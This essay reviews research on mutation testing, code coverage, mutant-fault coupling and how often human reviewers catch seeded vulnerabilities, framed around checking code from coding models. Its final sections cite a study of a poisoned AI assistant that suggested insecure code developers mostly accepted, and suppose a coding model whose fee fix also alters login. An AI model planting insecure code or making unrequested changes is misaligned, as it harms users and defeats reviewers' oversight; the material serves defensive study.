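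Real sets of mutants contain a lot of redundancy. In *Mutant Quality Indicators*, Papadakis, Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon mutated short programs from an online programming contest and recorded which tests killed which mutants. After removing the duplicates that a compiler could recognise, they grouped together mutants killed by exactly the same tests. Keeping one mutant from each group left only 21% of them. Tests that killed a select 1% or so of the mutants would kill all the others too. They warn that a tester could reach a good score by killing only the uninformative mutants. None of the programs was longer than 322 lines, and larger ones may have less redundancy.

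A single score also averages over kinds of change that tests catch at very different rates. In all ten systems that Petrić and colleagues studied, the tests did worse than average on boundary mutants, such as a change from "50 or more" to "more than 50". In the weakest case, the tests caught boundary mutants about a tenth as often as other kinds, so the overall score would greatly overstate how well those tests catch a wrong threshold.

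### Mutation scores and real faults

If most mutants are redundant or easy to detect, a suite's mutation score may be a poor guide to whether it would catch a particular real fault. Just and colleagues found a moderate to strong correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection, but they did not hold suite size constant. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) later held it constant in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, which covered 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs.

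For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew 10,000 suites of varying size. They recorded each suite's mutation score and whether it detected the fault. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly 0.35 to 0.75. They then drew another 10,000 suites at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was only about 0.05 to 0.20.

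Papadakis, Shin and colleagues concluded that much of the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was an effect of test suite size. They attributed the weakness of the remaining correlation to irrelevant mutants. For most faults, there was at least one mutant that nearly the same tests detected. But only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5 when this similarity was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 99% counted toward the mutation score but provided little information about the fault.

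Chen and colleagues raised a further objection to these low correlations, beyond their general case against fixing size. A suite either detects a given fault or doesn't, and a correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous score cannot reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its maximum is

*r*max = exp(−*z*²/2) ÷ √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of suites that detect the fault, and *z* is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area above it. The maximum is about 0.8 when half of the suites detect the fault. It falls to 0.58 when 10% or 90% of them do, and approaches zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

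In the experiment by Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, whether a test suite would detect a fault was often nearly certain. For one compiler fault, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detected it. A suite made of a random tenth of the pool would include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so the correlation between mutation score and detection could not exceed 0.56, however well the score predicted detection. At 11 of the 20 fixed suite sizes, most faults were detected by either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of suites.

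For another fault, which only one test in the pool detected, holding size constant raised the correlation from 0.39 to between 0.57 and 0.70. If size were simply inflating the correlation, the correlation should have fallen. The range of 0.05 to 0.20 therefore probably understates how informative a mutation score is, though the objection does not show how much higher the true figure would be.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, without using correlation, between the top 10% of suites by mutation score at each size and random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. The average gain was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. For the top 25% of suites, the gains fell to 8 and 18 points, so most of the benefit in C came from the suites with the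 very highest scores.

A high mutation score improves the odds of catching a fault, but how much varies greatly from fault to fault. For 93 of the Java faults, or 40%, the researchers found no significant improvement. A mutation score is therefore not enough to determine whether a test suite would catch one particular flaw of unknown kind and location.

### When the percentage becomes a target

Many organisations set a minimum for code coverage, and the percentage becomes less informative once developers write tests to reach it. Gay, Staats and colleagues note in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* that standards for avionics and other critical systems mandate coverage, and that powerful tools make it tempting to generate inputs just to meet the requirement. A generated input can run a line of code without anyone deciding what that line should do.

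Chen and colleagues showed that optimising a test suite for coverage can make it less likely to detect faults. They started with developers' test suites that detected known faults in Java programs, and built smaller suites from the same tests. They added a test only if it ran code that the tests already chosen had not run, and stopped once the smaller suite matched the original's coverage. Despite equal coverage, the smaller suites were substantially less likely to detect the fault, because the procedure had discarded tests that ran already covered code with different inputs or checked it in different ways.

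When Chen and colleagues instead chose tests based on the mutants each test killed, most of the smaller suites could still detect the fault. Killing mutants was therefore a better target than coverage, partly because it requires more tests. Coverage was the same before and after, so it could not have revealed the loss.

The advantage of mutants was much smaller when a tool wrote new tests. Just and colleagues used EvoSuite, a test generator that searches for tests that meet a chosen goal. Of the suites generated for branch coverage, 21.1% detected the real fault, compared with 24.1% of those generated to kill mutants. The suites generated to kill mutants were also much larger, averaging 171 tests rather than 21. The share of faults detected by at least one suite was about the same for both goals, at 156 of 352 for branch coverage and 152 of 350 for mutants.

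The conditions favoured the generator. It wrote tests only for the classes that contained the fault, and it took its expected results from the corrected program. Even so, more than three quarters of the suites missed the fault. The tool had limited time to search, so some suites probably fell short of their goal, and the detection rate might have been higher if all had reached it.

Based on their results, Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers against using a fixed coverage figure as a measure of quality, and suggested that the aviation requirement might add expense without necessarily improving the software. They thought a mutation score might be a better substitute, but acknowledged that finding a reliable measure was still an open problem. A team under pressure could reach a mutation score target fastest by killing the easy mutants first.

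### Where the two metrics help

Both metrics are much more useful as lists than as percentages. A coverage tool can list the lines that no test runs, and the tests cannot catch a fault in those lines, whether accidental or deliberate. Low coverage therefore shows that the tests would miss any fault in much of the code, while high coverage doesn't show that they would catch faults in the lines they run. "Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) still recommends coverage for finding the parts of a program that need more tests.

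A list of surviving mutants serves the same purpose for code that the tests do run. Google's engineers use mutants this way during code review, without a target score.

Chen and colleagues tested how well uncovered code and surviving mutants guide the choice of tests. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they built suites by adding the developers' tests one at a time. One procedure added a test only if it ran code the suite had not yet run, and the other only if it killed a mutant the suite had not yet killed. They repeated each procedure 100 times and compared the results with random selections of the same number of tests, which controlled for suite size without fixing it in advance.

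Choosing tests by coverage or by surviving mutants beat random selection on average. Coverage worked at least as well as mutants until the tests had covered all the code they could. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice, while surviving mutants still helped identify useful tests. Using coverage first and then switching to mutants worked best at every stage. Google's system follows much the same order, since it makes mutants only in lines that the tests already run.

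In this experiment, however, the pool always contained a test that detected the fault, because the developers had written one when they fixed it. So the experiment measured how quickly each guide led to an existing test. A developer with an untested line or a surviving mutant still has to think of the right test and work out the correct result.

Just and colleagues' pairs of test suites give some idea of how often a list of untested code or surviving mutants would have pointed to the missing test. In 222 of the 480 pairs, the fault-exposing test ran new code, so a coverage report would have listed at least some of the code it ran as untested. In another 153, the test ran no new code but killed at least one mutant that had survived the earlier tests. Developers who had worked through their surviving mutants might have written those tests sooner, but the researchers made the mutants from the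 corrected program, which developers don't have until they find the fault. In the remaining 105 pairs, or 22%, the test neither ran new code nor killed a new mutant, so neither list would have given developers a reason to write it.

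## Whether mutants stand in for real faults

Mutant survival rates can be used to judge how well tests catch real faults only if tests detect mutants and real faults similarly. Developers make mistakes that mutation tools don't, such as forgetting cases, misreading requirements and choosing the wrong method. Researchers have therefore studied faults that developers had already fixed and checked whether a surviving mutant could have pointed to the missing test. One could have for about 70% of those faults, though the usual standard for deciding this is fairly lenient.

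### How researchers test for coupling

Researchers count a real fault as coupled to a mutant only if the tests that expose the fault also kill the mutant and the earlier tests missed the mutant. If the earlier tests had already killed it, the mutant could not have revealed a gap in them.

Suppose the online shop accepts vouchers, and the delivery fee should depend on what the customer pays after the voucher. The program ignores vouchers when it sets the fee, so a customer with an order of 55 and a voucher for 10 pays only 45 but still gets free delivery. Someone notices, and the developer changes the program to subtract the voucher before comparing the total with 50, then adds a test for this order that expects a fee. The two old tests, for orders of 20 and 80, used no voucher.

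A researcher then makes mutants of the corrected program and runs the old tests and the new one on each.

| Mutant of the corrected program | Old tests | New test | Coupled to the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the voucher instead of subtracting it | survives | killed | yes |
| Replaces "50 or more" with "more than 50" | survives | survives | no |
| Makes delivery free for every order | killed | killed | no, because the old tests caught it |

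One mutant like the first is enough for the researcher to count the fault as coupled.

Killing the mutant would not necessarily have exposed the fault. A developer trying to kill the first mutant might test an order of 45 with a voucher for 10. The mutant adds the two, gets 55 and delivers for free, so the test fails and kills the mutant. But the faulty program compares 45 with 50 and correctly charges the fee, so the test passes and misses the fault. The mutant would have drawn the developer's attention to vouchers, but not necessarily to the right test.

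The developer could not have seen this mutant before the fix anyway. The faulty program had no subtraction for a tool to alter.

### How many real faults are coupled

Just and colleagues used this method on their 357 faults from five Java programs. They made about 230,000 mutants of the corrected code with common mutation operators, which replace constants and operators, alter conditions and delete statements. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. About a tenth would have needed a new or stronger mutation operator. For the remaining one in six or so, they could think of no mutation operator that would have helped.

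Some of this coupling came from code that the earlier tests had never run. The first test to run a piece of code will probably kill several mutants there, whatever the fault. When the fault-exposing test ran new code, it killed at least one new mutant 94% of the time, and 28 on average. When it ran no new code, it killed at least one new mutant 59% of the time, and two on average. The 59% figure is more relevant for faults in code that the tests already run.

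At Google, Petrović and colleagues repeated the exercise on the 1,502 high-priority bugs from their study of mutants on the same line. The bugs came from recent fixes in C++, Java, Python and Go. They generated almost 400,000 mutants and ran groups of tests more than 33 million times. They counted a mutant only if a tool could have made it in both the faulty and the corrected program, and if it survived the tests before the fix but was killed afterwards. The voucher mutant would fail the first condition. Even so, 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, were coupled to at least one mutant.

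Untested code partly explains the 73% but not this result, because the existing tests already ran the code in question. Other features of the study may have raised the figure. The median fix touched about 47 lines in three files, so some mutants may have had little to do with the bug. Just and colleagues had separated each fix from unrelated changes by hand, which was hardly feasible for the 1,502 bugs in this study.

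Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing could have prevented the coupled bugs, because a developer would have seen a surviving mutant during review. That seems right for some of the bugs, but a test that kills the mutant can still miss the bug, as in the voucher example. They argue that developers at Google write broader tests than killing a mutant requires, citing as evidence that these tests usually also kill the other possible mutants on the line.

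### The faults that mutants miss

Just and colleagues examined all 95 of their uncoupled faults by hand, and Petrović and colleagues examined a random 50 of their 459.

| Why no mutant was coupled to the fault | Just and colleagues (95 faults) | Petrović and colleagues (50 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| An existing operator was too limited | 25 | 14 |
| A useful operator was missing | 7 | 13 |
| No suitable operator exists | 63 | 23 |

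Better tools could deal with the first two groups, but with drawbacks. Mutation tools usually avoid deleting statements such as "return" because the altered program may not compile or may never finish, yet both teams found faults that such deletions would have represented. Petrović and colleagues also found many bugs in which a developer had used the wrong name for a variable or method. Operators that swap names exist, but they can easily quadruple the number of mutants. One of the faults that needed a new operator was in a charting library, where a developer had put text into a web page without first converting its special characters, an omission that can also be a security flaw.

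Most of the 63 faults in the table's bottom row were design errors. In 37, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Seven came from extra code that the developers later removed. Mutation operators alter or delete existing code, so they cannot recreate code that the corrected program no longer contains. They would have the same difficulty with harmful code that somebody adds to a program.

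Other faults in this group were small but too specific for a general rule to reproduce. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. This usually works, but it fails when the computer stores the product of two non-zero numbers as zero. Another program had one wrong entry in a table of special characters. A mutation tool can replace an entry with blank text, but it is unlikely to pick the particular wrong character that caused the fault.

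The Google sample also included subtle changes to configurations and errors in higher-level specifications or protocols. According to Petrović and colleagues, mutation testing helps developers check that they have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not that they have chosen the correct algorithm. If the shop's policy were to charge for delivery by weight, a program that compared the price with 50 would be wrong for many orders. Its tests could still kill every mutant if whoever wrote them had made the same mistake about the policy.

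If the 50 bugs are typical, no operator could have helped with about 14% of all the bugs in the Google study. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 18%, which includes the result for the Java programs.

### Most mutants match no known fault

A fault counts as coupled if even one mutant matches it, so most mutants can be irrelevant even when coupling is high. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter definition of coupling to measure both how many faults had a matching mutant and how many mutants matched a fault. They took 144 faults from the same five Java programs and made 32,002 mutants of the lines that the developers had changed. They called a mutant strongly coupled only if it failed exactly the tests that had exposed the fault, with the same errors.

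By this standard, 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 9.9% of the mutants were strongly coupled. The results varied by program. In a compiler with many internal checks, only 6 of 22 faults had a strongly coupled mutant, because mutants tended to set off those checks and make many unrelated tests fail. Gay and Salahirad left out faults whose changed lines yielded no usable mutants, so 51% may be too high.

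Coupling percentages are easy to misread because some count faults and others count mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses "fault coupling rate" for the share of mutants that are coupled to real bugs. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), that share was 23.5% for PIT and 38.9% for Major, two standard Java tools, and 52% for the best tool based on a language model. Just and colleagues also used Major when they found that 73% of faults were coupled to mutants. The two figures for Major do not conflict, because a tool's mutants can be coupled to most faults even if most of those mutants are not coupled to any.

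A survival rate counts every mutant equally, including those that behave unlike any recorded fault. It could therefore differ a lot from the rate at which real faults go undetected, even in a program where nearly every real fault is coupled to some mutant.

### Do mutants and real faults escape at the same rate?

Coupling doesn't settle this, because it concerns individual faults that tests had already missed. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared detection rates for mutants and faults directly in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*. They used 38 real faults that developers had found in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. They also used seven much smaller programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, as realistically as they could. For each program they drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests.

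In the program Space, the median suite detected 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. In the other seven programs, the suites detected fewer of the hand-seeded faults than of the mutants, by an average of 6 to 34 percentage points depending on the program. The hand-seeded faults were also harder to detect than the real faults in Space. On average, 3.5% of the available tests detected a given hand-seeded fault, compared with 14% for a real one.

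The researchers who first assembled the hand-seeded faults discarded about 38% of the original set because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. The difficulty of the remaining faults therefore reflects this selection at least as much as the skill of the people who planted them, so it doesn't establish that people are good at inventing subtle faults. Any experiment with seeded flaws has this problem to some degree, because its detection rate depends on how hard the researchers chose to make the flaws.

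The close match in Space is the best direct evidence that the survival rate of mutants can approximate the escape rate of real faults, but it comes from one program. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection. The two results could both be correct, because mutants and real faults can be equally easy to detect on average even if the test suites that catch the most mutants are not the ones that catch the most faults.

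Andrews, Briand and colleagues, in *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria* (2006), studied the Space program again, using test suites built to set levels of coverage, and again found that mutants predicted the detection of real faults well. They expected this to vary between organisations. If a team reviews its code thoroughly before testing, for example, most of the remaining faults will be hard to detect, and they suggested using only the mutants that are hardest to detect to represent them. By the same reasoning, a survival rate averaged over all mutants would understate how often tests miss a flaw that a careful reviewer has already missed.

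### Security vulnerabilities

Known vulnerabilities resemble sabotage more closely than ordinary bugs do, because an attacker can exploit them, though most were presumably accidents. *On the Coupling between Vulnerabilities and LLM-generated Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found standard mutation operators are unlikely to affect a program's security behaviour. The study therefore used CodeBERT, an early language model for code, to generate mutants by replacing one element of the code at a time with a plausible alternative.

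One study examined 45 vulnerabilities in Java projects, each with a corrected version and at least one test that demonstrated the vulnerability. The researchers made mutants of the corrected versions and kept the 7,725 that failed at least one of the projects' tests. For 32 of the 45 vulnerabilities, at least one mutant failed all the tests that demonstrated the vulnerability, with the same errors. For 11 of those 32, the only such mutants also failed other tests. For seven more vulnerabilities, a mutant failed the tests that demonstrated the vulnerability but with different errors, and for the remaining six, no mutant matched.

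As with ordinary faults, few of the mutants were relevant. Only 1.17% reproduced a vulnerability's test failures exactly, and 65% failed none of the tests that demonstrated a vulnerability. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same 45 vulnerabilities, trained a model to pick out the relevant mutants from their code alone. Four fifths of its picks were right, but it found only about half of the relevant mutants.

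The figure of 32 out of 45 is weaker evidence about undiscovered vulnerabilities than it seems. In one case, a malformed file could send a program into an endless loop. The developers fixed it by adding a check for an invalid negative value, and the matching mutant disabled that check by changing "less than" to "equal to". This mutant could not have been made in the vulnerable version, which had no such check. The experiment shows that tests written for a known vulnerability would often fail if somebody undid the fix, but not that surviving mutants would have led anyone to the vulnerability beforehand. Google's stricter condition, that the mutant must also be possible in the faulty program, would address this, but Garg and colleagues did not apply it.

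The unmatched vulnerabilities included the only one that involved faulty authentication (failure to properly check who a user is) and one of the three that involved permissions. There are too few examples of each type to say whether mutants are generally worse at representing access control flaws.

### What is left of the two assumptions

For a majority of real faults, the test that exposes the fault usually kills a mutant too, so the coupling effect holds in that limited sense. But the original claim was that tests which kill the mutants will also expose the faults, and the voucher example shows that a test can kill the mutants and still miss the fault. Evidence on that claim is weaker. Most of the test suites that EvoSuite generated to kill mutants missed the real fault, although they probably left many mutants alive. Surviving mutants are a good guide to where tests are thin, but killing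 them all would be a fairly weak guarantee that the tests expose real faults.

The competent programmer hypothesis is less well supported if it means that faulty programs are usually one or two small edits from correct ones. Petrović and colleagues cite research by Gopinath and others that found typical real faults to be more complex than mutants and rarely equivalent to them. The 37 wrong algorithms are also counterexamples. Andrews and colleagues thought in 2005 that their results supported the hypothesis, but they took it to mean that tests which kill mutants will detect programmers' faults. That is closer to the coupling effect, and their detection rates don't measure how far the faulty versions of Space were from a correct one.

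Mutation testing often doesn't need the stronger hypothesis. A test that catches a one-word mutant may also catch a fault that takes many lines to fix, and the coupling figures suggest that this is common. The 1980 argument by elimination does need the hypothesis, because if the algorithm is wrong, killing every nearby mutant doesn't show whether the program is correct.

### Which faults the survival rates describe

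Google's mutant survival rate of 12.5% and Facebook's of 60% to 70% both come from single, local changes to code that developers were preparing to use. The rates are reasonable guides to how often similar faults would survive, such as a missing statement, a wrong comparison or a check that no longer works. Facebook's mutants probably look more like real mistakes than Google's, but they are still local edits.

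Neither rate covers wrong algorithms, bad configurations or mistaken specifications, and none of these studies measured how often such faults escape the tests. The rate could be lower than for mutants, because a badly wrong algorithm may fail many tests at once. It could also be much higher if the person who wrote the tests shared the programmer's misunderstanding. The coupling studies cannot settle this, because they include only faults that somebody noticed and, in the Java studies, reproduced with a test. Undiscovered faults may be less like mutants. Sabotage adds a further difficulty, because the saboteur can choose which kind of fault to make.

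Both rates also assume the code was correct before the tool changed it. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, the models whose tests killed more mutants also caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model configurations. Among test suites from the same model, the correlation was weak.

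Zhao and colleagues also had the models write tests from the buggy code, but they did not calculate mutation scores for those tests. They would first have had to discard every test that failed on the buggy code, including the tests that exposed the bug. The same problem arises when a coding model writes a flawed function from scratch. There is no correct version to mutate, and if few mutants of the flawed version survived, that would show only that the tests detect changes to its current behaviour.

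## How much human reviewers catch

A reviewer who knows what a new function is for can notice that it does the wrong thing, even without a correct version to compare it with and even if every test passes. Reviewers might therefore catch wrong algorithms and misunderstood requirements, which mutants cannot represent. But mutation studies measure tests and rarely measure whether a reviewer would notice the mutant, so most of the evidence on reviewers comes from experiments with seeded flaws. In two such experiments, the share of developers who found a given vulnerability ranged from 3% to 65% when nobody had told them to look for one.

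### How a seeded-flaw experiment works

Researchers measure detection rates by having a group of developers review the same flawed code and counting how many report each flaw. They can't calculate this rate for everyday reviews, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed.

The experiments differ from real work in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Participants have never seen the code, usually can't question its author and suffer no consequences if they miss something. Reviewers who know the codebase and will have to maintain it might do better. But participants also know researchers are watching, and they review one short piece of code with no others waiting. People who volunteer for an unpaid experiment and finish it are probably also more conscientious than average. The rate also depends on how hard the flaws are to find, which the researchers decide.

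### Reading code compared with running it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared reading code with two ways of testing it. They recruited 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who had ten years' experience on average. Each professional worked on three programs of about 150 to 365 lines, using a different method for each:

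- **Code reading.** Without running the program, the reader worked out what each part did, built this up into a description of the whole program and compared it with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** The tester chose inputs from the specification, including boundary values, and checked the program's output.
- **Structural testing.** The tester wrote tests to run every statement, and only then received the specification to check the output against.

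The three programs had 28 faults in total, most of them mistakes by the original programmers. The professionals found an average of 5.09 faults per program by reading the code, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. Reading was also the fastest, at 3.3 faults an hour compared with 1.8 for each kind of testing.

Even so, the professionals found only about half of the faults across all three methods, while believing they had found 75%. The published differences between the methods imply that they found about 60% by reading. Readers judged their own performance most accurately, whereas the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. Testers also reported only 70% of the faults that showed up in the output of their own tests.

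The advantage of reading is less certain than these averages suggest. Among the students, readers found no more faults than functional testers. Basili and Selby also cite two earlier experiments. One found three-person code reviews and functional testing equally effective, and the other found reading less effective. It seems safe to conclude that careful reading can match testing by hand, but that either one alone misses a large share of the faults.

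Readers and testers also differed in the kinds of faults they caught. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, compared with 31% for functional testers and 25% for structural testers. Functional testers found two thirds of the control faults, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement, while readers found 43%. The delivery-fee mutant that replaced "50 or more" with "more than 50" is a control fault, so a reader may be more likely to miss it than a tester who tries boundary values.

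### Reviewing a change with a planted vulnerability

Most reviewers today read a single change on a screen and leave comments, which is much quicker than checking a whole program against its specification. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recreated this kind of review online. Their 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years' professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not tell them at first that the study was about security.

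Each participant saw one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by unchecked user input. In one version, the program placed the user's text directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add instructions. This weakness, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and popular comics. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, and a negative number worked in the user's favour. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, included to check that participants were making an effort.

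Of 80 participants, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. For the ordinary bug, the figure was 76 of 146 (52%). Both vulnerabilities have the same cause and a similar remedy, so reviewers probably did better on the injection because they recognised it. Many who found it said it was common and easy to spot.

Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Sixty participants never found the vulnerability, and 45 of them had reviewed the code with the unchecked number.

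This part of the experiment had no comparison group that looked again without a warning. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the second reading, though a later experiment removed that doubt.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups. All participants reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered users for a web service and had two vulnerabilities. The code wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that security specialists have long considered broken. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests.

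One group received no further instructions. Only 1 of its 33 members found the logged password, and 7 found the outdated algorithm. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and was given a definition of a vulnerability. Of its 41 members, 19 found the logged password and 25 found the outdated algorithm.

The results of both experiments compare as follows.

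| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), after a second look |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), after a second look |
| Outdated algorithm | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%), in a separate group |
| Password in a log file | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%), in a separate group |

Braz and colleagues report that instructed participants were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when detection rates are this high. Across both flaws, the detection rate was 12% without instructions and 54% in the three groups that received them, about four and a half times as high. This is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instruction. The 3% comes from a single person, so it is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be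 as high as 16%.

The other two groups received the same instruction along with a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 items based on a widely used security guide, and the other's had only the seven items relevant to this code. Both lists included items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. Neither group did significantly better than the group given only the instruction. Some participants had found the flaws before they consulted the list, and a few read it only after finishing the review or ignored it. Others read the relevant item but did not know enough to apply it, including one who had considered MD5 a good choice.

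Participants' explanations suggest two reasons for missing a flaw. Some had not been thinking about security. One who missed the logged password said, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Telling reviewers to consider security can correct this. Others did not know that the algorithm was weak, or did not see how anyone could exploit a negative number, and telling them to look harder was not enough. This would explain why the warning in the first experiment helped much more with the familiar SQL injection than with the unchecked number.

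People are also reluctant to think about security unprompted when they write code. Braz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 computer science students had to store passwords. None of the 20 who received no security instructions stored them securely, while 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

A team that doesn't trust its coding model could give reviewers a similar instruction for every change. The experiments do not show whether the effect would last, because each participant reviewed only one piece of code, and it always contained a flaw. Someone who has read several hundred sound changes in a row may pay less attention to the next one, even with a clear instruction. The instruction also told participants to look for security problems, and a harmful change to a price or a threshold may not look like one.

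Braz and colleagues also could not measure how often an instructed reviewer would reject a sound change, because every participant received flawed code. They cite an older experiment as evidence that security review is relatively ineffective. In that experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more of the real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. Some of the difference between reviewers may therefore come from how readily they object rather than how well they can tell good code from bad.

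### Reviews in real projects

Reviewers in real projects seem to behave much like the uninstructed participants. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) drew on 10 interviews and 182 survey responses, and found that most developers did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. In *A security perspective on code review* (2016), di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws.

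The 1% shows that security is a small part of what reviewers discuss, even in a browser, which has to handle hostile web pages. It doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities they catch. Most changes presumably contain no vulnerability, so even perfect reviewers would seldom have reason to mention one.

Some evidence from real projects suggests that review still helps. Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, found that adopting code review may reduce security problems in open-source projects already prone to them. However, projects that introduce review may tighten other practices at the same time, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to review alone.

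Adding reviewers is an obvious remedy for a low detection rate. If each reviewer has a probability *d* of finding a flaw, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

Instructed reviewers found the logged password 46% of the time. At that rate, at least one of two reviewers would find it 71% of the time, and at least one of three would find it 84% of the time. At the 3% rate for uninstructed reviewers, at least one of three would find it only 9% of the time. Briefly instructing one reviewer would thus have improved detection far more than adding two uninstructed reviewers.

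The formula is probably optimistic for real teams. Colleagues often share training and habits, so they tend to miss the same things, and each may count on somebody else to check. One participant who missed the outdated algorithm had assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Evidence from real projects is mixed. The Chromium study by di Biase and colleagues found initial evidence that reviews with more than two reviewers do better on security, but Braz and colleagues cite another Chromium study that contradicts earlier findings favouring more reviews and more reviewers.

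### Reviewing code written by AI

A developer who accepts code from an AI assistant is also that code's first reviewer. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 30 professional developers, some of whom unknowingly used an assistant that the researchers had tampered with so that it suggested insecure code. Developers who asked this assistant to write code from a description accepted the insecure code in 70% to 90% of instances.

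The percentages are based on few people, since the 30 developers were split into three groups. The developers were also trying to complete programming tasks, and people probably read code less critically when they need it for a task than when they are asked to review it. But many developers now work this way, and if they accept a suggestion without checking it carefully, the colleague who reviews the finished change may be the only other person to read it.

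Saying that they distrust AI may do little to protect people from sabotaged code. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, about nine in ten of them students, on how far they trusted code from AI tools. Only 12% said they often trusted tools that write code from a description, and nobody said they always did. Yet those who distrusted the tools mostly worried that the code would not work or would not do what they wanted, and only three people in the whole survey gave security as a reason. Code that works but has a hidden weakness would not raise the more common worry.

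The survey included a short test in which participants had to point out the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code. Of the participants, 41% found the badly handled security key in one piece, 18% found the misused encryption in the other, and only 8% found both. People who reported more experience in security scored only slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.18), but those with a security background were more willing to trust AI-written code. Oh and colleagues suggest that they felt able to spot any problems themselves, in which case they were somewhat overconfident.

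These results date from 2023, and developers have had much more practice with AI tools since then. They may have become better at checking the code or more used to accepting it. The amount of code to review has also grown. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted AI agents, but their data do not show how much time reviewers spent on each line.

Careful reading is slow. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, or roughly 80 lines an hour, and still missed about half of the faults. At that pace, a change of 1,000 lines would take more than twelve hours. The programs had no comments, which made them harder to read than usual. But even at several times the speed, nobody could read everything a heavily used coding model produces.

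Evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is mixed. In the experiment on instructions, Braz and colleagues found that participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the logged password, and that those who were interrupted for longer were less likely to. Time made no significant difference to whether they noticed the outdated algorithm. Basili and Selby found no relationship between the time people spent and the number of faults they found. One explanation is that extra time helps reviewers notice a line they would have skipped, but not recognise a weakness they have never heard of. If so, rushing would mainly make reviewers miss flaws they could have recognised.

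### What reviewers can question

The low detection rates come from tasks in which the reviewer had to find a specific flaw in a few lines of code. Reviewers can also ask whether a change should exist at all. Suppose a coding model is asked to correct the online shop's delivery fee, and its change also alters how customers log in. Even if all the tests pass and the reviewer finds nothing wrong with the new code, the reviewer could still ask why a change to the delivery fee affects the login.

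Tests also depend on what their author believed the program should do. If the shop's policy is to charge by weight, but the programmer and the tester both thought it was by price, only someone who knows the policy will see the mistake. Basili and Selby point out that people can read a design document before any code exists, whereas a test needs a program to run. Braz and colleagues cite interviews in which twelve industry experts said that many of the best techniques for finding security problems involve one person questioning another.

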